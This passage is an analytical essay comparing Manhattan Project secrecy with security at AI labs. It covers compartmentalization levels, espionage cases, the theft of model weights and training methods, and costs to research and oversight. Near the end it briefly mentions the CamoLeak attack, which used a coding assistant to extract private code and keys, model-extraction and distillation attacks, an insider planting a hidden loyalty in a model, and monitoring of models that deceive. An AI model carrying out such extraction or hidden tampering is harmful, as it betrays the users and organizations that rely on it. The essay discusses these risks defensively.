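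Historians also dispute that Bothe's measurement decided anything. Much of the story comes from Werner Heisenberg, the German project's most famous physicist, who increasingly shifted the blame to Bothe after the war. Mark Walker, who studied the project's secret reports, concluded that a new weapon had little priority as long as Germany seemed to be winning. When the war turned against Germany, the army had to concentrate on what could help it soon.

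*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the original measurements. Bothe measured how far neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite, a distance called the diffusion length, *L*. He calculated the absorption as 1/(3*N*²*SL*²), where *N* is the density of atoms and *S* is how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Bothe used the accepted value of *S*, and Fermi used nearly the same one. The accepted value was about a fifth too low, which made Bothe's absorption figure about a fifth too high.

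With the error corrected, the German graphite's neutron absorption was 7.7 millibarns, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron, instead of 9.2. A German theorist had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8. The figure for the best American graphite of 1942, which went into Fermi's first reactor, was 4.1. An accurate measurement would therefore have shown that a chain reaction with German graphite was barely conceivable, rather than impossible.

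Bothe's other error was to blame the carbon for absorption that came largely from traces of boron. Fermi's figure for carbon's absorption was 3.0, against Bothe's 7.5, and seeing it might have made the Germans suspicious. (Fermi's figure was probably the product of experimental errors, though it was close to the modern value.) But Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron without Fermi's help and reported it in April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, on the grounds that purer material was practically impossible to make. The Americans had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

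Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Park and colleagues note that the German army collected the scientists' reports and distributed them on a need-to-know basis. If secrecy kept Bothe from correcting his mistake, the army's secrecy may have contributed as much as Fermi's silence.

They make a strong case that materials and priorities had ruled out graphite by 1942. It is harder to be sure that Fermi's figure would have changed nothing in 1940, when the choice was still open. Szilard's caution was reasonable given what he knew, but "doomed" is much too strong.

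### Other lessons from the same project

In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim cite the Manhattan Project as an attempt to secure a complex system that failed despite enormous stakes. They conclude that AI labs need to make an extraordinary effort and begin early, because security is hard to add later. Aschenbrenner reads the project the opposite way but also wants an early start. Ladish and Heim's reading fits the evidence better, since Soviet spies got the design. Neither reading settles whether any effort would be enough.

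In *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tschirhart and Stockton use Los Alamos to illustrate what an AI project would need, but doubt that anyone could reproduce it, because engineers who dislike isolation can now join a startup or a rival company eager to hire them. They describe Los Alamos as stricter than it was, writing that staff could not communicate with the outside world and could discuss work only with their closest colleagues. Staff could send censored letters, and scientists talked freely inside the fence. Those milder conditions may be somewhat easier to reproduce than the article suggests, but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were able to spy under them.

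*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) uses "Manhattan Project" mainly as a label for a national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. After their company, Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers and lab researchers, Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Researchers told them that a single algorithmic insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes.

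Security barriers cannot stop someone from giving away secrets in a ten-minute conversation, and Harris and Harris do not believe perfect security is possible. They want counterintelligence officers to actively look for spies and disrupt the intelligence services that run them. The wartime record offers some support for this, since the Army's successes in Berkeley and Chicago came from surveillance of people already under suspicion. But most of the evidence that spies have penetrated the AI labs comes from anonymous interviews, which readers cannot check.

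AI labs face a vetting problem similar to Groves's. He needed scientists whom a strict security officer would have excluded, and the labs depend heavily on researchers born in China. AI Frontiers reports that by some measures nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from there. Excluding them would remove some possible spies but also a great deal of talent, some of which would go to China. The United States lost talent this way in the 1950s, when it deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, over unproven suspicions. He went on to build missiles for China. Harris and Harris recognize this drawback and want a faster, better clearance process that would admit foreign talent.

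### Whether the comparison feeds an arms race

Calling AI the next atomic bomb may make the world more dangerous. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warns that leaders who think a contest is existential and nearly over "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it. He cites the domino theory, the fear that if one country became communist its neighbors would follow, which helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War.

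Kannegieter also argued that language models could not reason and that AGI by 2027 was unlikely. That technical case now looks weak. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay against events up to May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. But the political danger remains even if AGI is close, because frightened governments would then have less time to think.

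Believing in a race can also create one, because a government that regards second place as fatal will hurry even if no rival is near, and its rivals will see this and hurry too. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, for example, but the German army had decided by early 1942, before Groves took charge, that nuclear work would not be decisive for the war.

Harris and Harris reply that the danger of escalation exists with or without a national project. A private company that came close to building a superweapon would also provoke China, which might steal the model and sabotage the company's data centers. They add that China is already pushing hard. Aschenbrenner answers that a secure lead of a year or two would give America time to make its systems safe, while a lead of a month or two would force it to rush.

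These replies are persuasive as a defense of stricter security, because preventing theft takes nothing from China that it has a right to and may lessen the pressure to race. They are much weaker as a defense of everything Harris and Harris propose, which includes actively delaying Chinese AI development. China would reasonably treat sabotage of its laboratories as an attack, whatever private American companies were doing.

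### Stolen designs and stolen weights

The most important difference between the two cases is how soon a thief can use the stolen secret. After obtaining the bomb design, the Soviet Union still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and plants, and test a weapon. A country that stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had the file, if it already had suitable computers.

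Aschenbrenner compares the theft of a model to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison understates the problem in one way, because a model, unlike a bomb, can be copied and reused. In other ways it overstates the problem. A stolen model is fixed at the moment of theft, while its makers will go on to build better ones. The thief also needs enough chips to use it heavily. Harris and Harris point out that the United States could get better results from the same model if it had more computing power to run it. These advantages would shrink if the stolen model could do AI research well enough to improve itself.

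Dubach argues that the analogy fails because states could control uranium and plutonium, whereas nobody can control copies of a file. He is right about the materials but goes too far in writing that control over them is why Manhattan Project secrecy survived. The secrecy did not survive, and the need for these materials held the Soviet Union back. Advanced chips now play a similar role in AI. Harris and Harris report that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, has said American export controls on chips are the main limit on Chinese progress.

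Algorithmic secrets resemble the bomb design more closely than weights do. A thief who steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers who can make it work, but can spend less and run fewer failed experiments. In a hypothetical case from Harris and Harris, stolen methods let a rival train a $10 billion model for $1 billion. A spy can deliver less if progress comes mainly from larger computers, or if it depends on a senior researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying, which is difficult to write down and smuggle out.

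The Soviet precedent is therefore a fair guide to the theft of methods but much too reassuring about the theft of weights.

### Whether the secrets leaked on schedule

Aschenbrenner predicted that within 12 to 24 months the labs would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI and promptly leak them to China. That period ended in June 2026. Linwei Ding's theft of AI files from Google does not count as such a leak, since it took place in 2022 and 2023, before the period began. The government also did not step in to prevent a leak in the way he wanted. Dubach found no merger of the labs into a national project by May 2026, and export controls had loosened.

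The gap between American and Chinese models is the most visible evidence, but it is ambiguous. In late 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest American models on the market by some months. The real gap was probably wider, because American labs also had stronger unreleased models. Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. He also thought that without the new methods China would stall once it ran out of training text. China did not stall, so either the methods leaked or it had other ways of getting them.

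In January 2025, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. OpenAI had released o1 only months earlier, and it was then the most advanced model the company offered to users. Harris and Harris credit DeepSeek with three simple techniques, which it published, that together made its training more than ten times as efficient. Harris and Harris see this as significant independent progress, although they also advise assuming that China knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have. If both are true, outsiders can't easily tell which methods a Chinese lab invented and which it got from American labs.

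Chinese labs can also hire people who already know the methods. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had tried to recruit nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. Distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one's answers, lets a lab learn from a rival's model without any insider. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek did this with o1. Compartmentalization would not prevent distillation, because the rival needs only a customer's access to the model.

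One would therefore expect a small gap from successful spying, but also from good engineers who read papers, recruit widely and study their competitors' products. A large gap would not prove that the secrets were safe, since the Soviet Union lagged by four years even though it had the American design. Judging Aschenbrenner's forecast would take direct evidence, such as a defector's account, a prosecution or intercepted messages like those that exposed Fuchs.

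## What compartmentalization would mean inside an AI lab

A lab can keep its model weights in a few guarded places. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, and most people who use the model need only its answers, which software can return without releasing the weights. The research organization RAND (2024) used these facts to design a five-level plan for protecting weights. At the second level, a lab keeps weights only on servers, not laptops. At the third, it reduces the number of people with access, and at the fourth, it installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy one terabyte, which would give a security team time to notice.

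Algorithmic secrets are much harder to confine. RAND observed that a model's architecture, the structure its designers choose before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the lab. Many people also need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run efficiently.

### The RAND study and its limits

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework from model weights to methods. It makes compartmentalization the central principle because a lab cannot gather its methods in one place. The same training recipe may exist as code, as a document, in chat messages and in several researchers' heads. Some of the most valuable methods are also easy to leak. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that someone could have revealed it in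 conversation at a party.

The study drew on 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature. They listed 44 ways to steal a method, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing a researcher into an apparently innocent conversation. Participants worried most about attacks that work through people. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or former employees, because such attacks depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

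The study then defines five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker the lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider |
| ISL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support |
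| ISL5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's support |

These levels rest on expert judgment, not on tests in which someone attacked a lab built to each standard. Most participants came from security, and only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the study is more likely to be right about how spies work than about how much the levels would hinder research. It also leaves each lab to decide which level each secret needs.

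### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. One of its teams has a training recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, is deciding what training data to collect and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. ISL1 adds ordinary security practices, such as encrypted messages and stronger logins, but Chen can still read all of the other team's files, and so can anyone who takes over an employee's account.

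At ISL2, access begins to depend on an informal need to know. Chen cannot open the files, so she asks her manager, who asks the leader of the recipe team. The team leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but withholds the recipe. Only managers' judgment maintains the boundary. Group leaders at Los Alamos had similar discretion, though Oppenheimer's rules favored disclosure more.

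ISL3 turns the habit into a formal system. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own nondisclosure agreement. Chen is in the SUMMIT compartment and the recipe is in ALPINE, so an ALPINE researcher writes Chen a summary that omits the techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An insider who collected material from one compartment after another would leave a trail of such records and alerts.

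At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all of SUMMIT's servers still cannot read ALPINE's data. Two people in ALPINE must approve Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a mark that identifies her as the recipient, and the operating system tracks any document she derives from it.

At ISL5 the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and nobody may belong to both compartments. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request passes through administrators who have no clearance for technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device. Nobody may work on these secrets from home, and some staff might have to live on site. Aschenbrenner's sealed rooms and rigid siloing belong roughly at this level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs can probably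 start on the first three levels now, but the top two would take years of preparation and might need government help.

At ISL2 and above, Chen gets much the same summary. The higher levels make it harder for an attacker to reach the recipe, but they also make it harder for Chen to ask follow-up questions, which research usually requires. The example understates the drawbacks of compartmentalization because Chen already knows what to ask. Somebody in ALPINE might know that her preferred data would ruin the recipe but not be allowed to tell her unprompted, much as Los Alamos scientists could not freely warn Oak Ridge about the danger of dissolved uranium.

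No level keeps the recipe from the people in ALPINE. One of them could explain it to a rival in conversation, just as Klaus Fuchs could give away the secrets of implosion because he worked on it. ISL5 relies on government-style vetting and travel restrictions to counter this, which may reduce the risk but cannot remove it.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation separates the benefit of having fewer people know a secret from the benefit of dividing secrets. As an illustration with an invented figure, suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1 percent chance of betraying it. The chance that at least one of *n* people betrays it is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 1,000 people and 5 percent for 50.

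Now suppose a lab divides its secrets among four compartments of 50 people each. The chance of losing at least one compartment's secrets is 18 percent, and the chance of losing all four is about 6 in a million. If the same 200 people all knew everything, the chance of a betrayal would still be 18 percent, but a single traitor could give away all the secrets. Compartments therefore limit how much each traitor can reveal, but they don't make betrayal less likely.

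The tiny probability of losing all four secrets holds only if nobody belongs to more than one compartment. If ten executives and senior engineers know all four, the chance that at least one of them betrays everything is 1 percent, more than a thousand times higher. This is a good argument for ISL5's ban on belonging to several top compartments, and it also shows that a few exceptions would remove most of the protection against losing everything.

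The independence assumption is doubtful too. A foreign intelligence service that wants all four secrets will look for a recruit in each compartment, and one recruit may lead it to another, as Julius Rosenberg led the Soviets to David Greenglass. A grievance shared across the company could lead several people to betray it at once. If betrayals cluster, losing all four secrets is more likely than the calculation implies, even if the average employee is no less loyal. The calculation also leaves out people who give secrets away without realizing it.

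### What the labs do now

OpenAI tightened its controls in 2024 and accelerated the effort after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarized in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. It also vetted staff more closely. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company walled off code, data and even conversations between teams while developing o1. It introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, isolated some systems from outside networks, and blocked unapproved internet connections. ISL4 includes similar measures, but the levels are cumulative, so adopting a few of them does not bring a lab to that level.

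Some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person as saying, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the system. All-or-nothing access is a poor version of need to know because it gives some people more information than their work requires and others less.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to model weights and had begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's 2024 security levels to guide how strongly the company should protect its models. Both policies mainly concern weights, while OpenAI's reported changes also restrict who may hear about a method.

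The best-documented theft by an insider took place at Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced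 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

Ding took documents about hardware, not model weights. Copying thousands of pages leaves traces that software can detect, so his case is little help in understanding how to protect the hardest secrets to protect, those a person can memorize. The law seems to be a modest deterrent, since each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years.

The latest incident involved a lab's own research systems. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its frontier training after a breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company then removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which is access an account keeps even when it doesn't need it. This applies need to know to when an account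 has access, as well as to who has it. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of AI models at work, which had not covered every task in which a model used tools.

### Leaks that Groves did not have to stop

The Army could draft a suspect chemist and send him to northern Canada, but an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor. California, where most of the large American labs have their headquarters, generally does not enforce noncompete agreements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realize that what they know is secret. They recommend nondisclosure agreements and careful exit procedures, but researchers who leave will still remember which experiments failed. Compartments help because each person who leaves knows only part of the whole. A rival that hires from several teams can still put the parts together, as Moscow did with its spies' reports.

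Compartments do nothing against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers from a lab's model. A more direct attack reconstructs part of the lab's model. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover embedding matrices from OpenAI models. These tables link words to the numbers a model works with. Experts disagree widely about how much further such attacks could go. A lab can defend against both methods by limiting how many questions a customer asks and looking for suspicious patterns, but tight limits also inconvenience honest customers.

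AI assistants are a harder problem because they become more useful the more they can read. Fortune (2026) describes the same dilemma for intelligence agencies, which depend on need to know. An assistant that searches a lab's entire codebase may show employees code from compartments they cannot enter. Outsiders may also exploit it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak that used GitHub's coding assistant to extract source code and access keys from private repositories.

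One remedy is to let the assistant search only the documents that the person asking could open. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) warns that a system without such checks can cause security incidents. The remedy does not work for secrets that a model has absorbed in training, because they no longer carry a label that software could check. A lab would have to keep such secrets out of the training data or train a separate assistant for each compartment, and either choice would make the assistants less helpful. ISL4 also bars developers who handle sensitive methods from using outside companies' coding assistants.

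### The costs

The experts in the RAND study agreed that protecting methods requires compartmentalization and that insiders are a primary risk, but they differed on how far to go. Some with backgrounds in cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against foreign states. Advocates of strict security and those who stressed the lost productivity generally accepted both that strict security was needed and that it would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth the disruption. The study could not settle this because it did not estimate how much harm the theft of any given secret would do.

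Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the ban on belonging to several compartments is especially disruptive in AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from different areas. They suggest organizing the work so that few people need to cross a boundary. That may suit mature techniques, but in exploratory research nobody knows yet which ideas belong together. A more promising approach is to reserve the top levels for a few secrets. Some methods give a lab an advantage for only weeks, and protecting those at ISL5 would probably hurt the lab more than losing them.

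A safety researcher investigating why a model deceives its users may need to know about its training data, its training method and its later adjustments, which a strict lab might put in three separate compartments. The job would justify access to all three under a need-to-know rule, but that access would add safety staff to the small group whose betrayal could lose the lab everything. The lab could instead let them test the finished model freely and send questions to each compartment, but they would then depend, like Dr. Chen, on other people's summaries. Full access for a handful of safety researchers seems better, because otherwise nobody may notice a hazard that arises from the combination of data, method and adjustments.

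Secrecy does not prevent tampering either. IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that governments and companies pay too little attention to integrity, which means keeping AI systems free of secret or unauthorized changes. Strict compartments might help an insider who planted a hidden loyalty in a model, since fewer colleagues could inspect the whole. But some ISL4 measures, such as two-person approval and logs that nobody can overwrite, would make tampering harder.

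Compartments also make whistleblowing harder. An employee who sees one fragment of a dangerous project may not recognize the danger, and one who does has signed an agreement not to discuss the compartment. RAND's framework includes reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upward. But an internal channel is of little use when the complaint is about the people who run it. Outside inspectors with the right to enter every compartment would be a stronger safeguard, if the lab did not choose them. A small number could be enough, but they would need more independence than the seven legislators who learned about the bomb and kept it secret from their colleagues.

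Compartmentalization gives whoever can see every compartment power over everyone who cannot. Groves had that power, but he answered to Stimson and Roosevelt. The head of a private lab answers to a board, which may know only what management tells it. Executives already control an open lab, but hundreds of employees there can understand what the executives are doing, and can object or resign. At ISL5 most employees could not understand what the executives were doing, so outside overseers would have to check the executives instead.
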